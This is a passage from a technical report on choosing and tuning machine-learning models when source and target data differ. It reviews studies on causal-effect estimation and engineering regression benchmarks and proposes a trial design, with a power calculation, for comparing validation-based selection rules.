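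Machlanski, Samothrakis and Clarke (2023), in *Hyperparameter Tuning and Model Evaluation in Causal Effect Estimation*, studied this problem on four standard benchmark data sets. They combined common effect estimators with different prediction models and hyperparameters, then compared selection by practical scores with selection by the true effects. When they selected by the true effects, tuning was enough for most estimators to match the best published results. Performance was significantly worse when they selected by the practical scores, and the choice of hyperparameters mattered more than the choice of estimator.

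In their results, a score aimed at the target quantity, treatment effects, instead of observed outcomes sometimes ranked the candidate models better without selecting a better one. But selecting on observed outcomes can also lead to a poor choice. They illustrated this with a wave-shaped curve and most of the treated examples missing. The model with the lowest error on observed outcomes missed the curve where treated data were absent, while a model with a higher observed error estimated the effects much better.

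One practical score compares the candidates with a second model's estimates of the missing effects, much as predicted labels are used under covariate shift. Machlanski and colleagues call this arguably paradoxical, because a model that could estimate the effects accurately would make selection unnecessary. Wang's analysis of predicted labels partly answers this objection, because a labelling model with little bias can rank candidates well even if it is too noisy for prediction. Checking the bias, however, requires the missing outcomes.

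### Tuning on source data as the shift grows

An October 2026 study, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured how the gains from source-only tuning change as the shift increases. It tests methods that predict a range for each value, using seven engineering data sets on subjects such as concrete strength and ship resistance. The range should be narrow but contain the true value 95% of the time. The study measures this with the Winkler score, which is the width of the range plus a penalty whenever the true value falls outside it.

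For each method, the search tried between 3 and 12 settings, always including the default, and kept the one with the best score on source validation data. The study then tested whether larger gains over the default on validation data were associated with larger gains on test data. Under the soft shift, source and target overlapped but had different mixes of inputs. Under the hard shift, source and target did not overlap on a key input in five data sets, and the relation between inputs and labels changed in the other two.

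| Test data | Rank correlation between validation gain and test gain | Tuned setting beat the default |
|---|---|---|
| Same population as the source | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Source validation was therefore about as useful under the soft shift as with no shift, and useless on average under the hard shift. That average combines large gains and large losses. For one method, the tuned setting made the score 419% worse on data from a ship's gas turbine and 60% better on data about heating buildings.

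These correlations do not measure regret, and the study did not try weighted or matched selection. But it does show that weighting would have left little data for selection. Some of its methods set aside a fifth of the training data to calibrate their ranges. Under the soft shift, the density ratios cut the effective size of that set to 12 examples for the heating data and 7 for the yacht resistance data. Using exact ratios instead of estimates did not make the weighted method give an answer more often, so the shortage came from the shift itself.

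### The missing comparison

No study published by late 2026 appears to have compared random, matched, weighted and predicted-label selection on the same candidates. The closest studies each leave out something important.

| Study | Selection rules compared | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weill and Wang's raisin data | Plain, weighted, predicted labels | No matching, and weighting also changed the training |
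| Setinek and colleagues | Plain, weighted, Deep Embedded Validation | No overlap between source and target |
| *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts* | Plain, target-like resample | Two candidates and a known density ratio |
| Ericsson and colleagues | Source accuracy and 14 label-free scores | No weighting or matching |

A decisive trial would train one pool of candidate models and apply every selection rule to it. The candidates should differ in settings that affect which inputs a model gets wrong, such as regularisation strength, because otherwise every rule may select the same one. Each rule would use the same number of reserved source examples, either as a validation set or to train a labelling model.

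A simple way to grade the shifts is to use the engineering benchmark's soft shift, which assigns each example to the source with probability 1/(1 + exp(kz)) and otherwise to the target. Here z is a standardised input, and k is 1.5 in the benchmark. The density ratio is then proportional to exp(kz). Raising k from zero would take the trial from no shift to a severe one, and the shift is guaranteed to be a covariate shift as long as z is among the model's inputs. Because the true ratio is known, the trial could run matching and weighting with both true and estimated ratios and measure how much regret comes from estimating the ratio.

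A shared pool isolates the effect of the choice, but it doesn't show how much performance suffers when target-like examples are taken out of training. The trial should therefore also give each rule the same labelled data and computing time, let it make its own split, and retrain the model it selects. If matching did better than the other rules with the shared pool but worse in this second comparison, the likely reason would be the smaller training set. The Uber experiment could not separate these effects, and it used validation only for early stopping.

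Measuring regret requires target labels that none of the selection rules use. The candidate that performs best on a finite target test set does so partly by luck, which is why Machlanski and colleagues call such a benchmark a weak oracle. This luck doesn't affect comparisons between rules, because the best candidate's error cancels when we subtract one rule's regret from another's.

The trial would need many tasks, because the differences may be small. Plain validation's average regret in Zaveri's development study was under one point. If the difference between two rules' regrets has a standard deviation of 2 points across tasks, an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half a point takes about

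(1.96 + 0.84)² × (2/0.5)² ≈ 125 independent tasks.

Repeated splits of one data set would not count as independent tasks. The trial should use other data sets to fix the caliper, the ratio estimator, the labelling penalty and the performance measure beforehand, so that no rule benefits from settings chosen after the results are known. It should report average regret and how often each rule does much worse than a random split, since a few very bad choices can outweigh many small gains.
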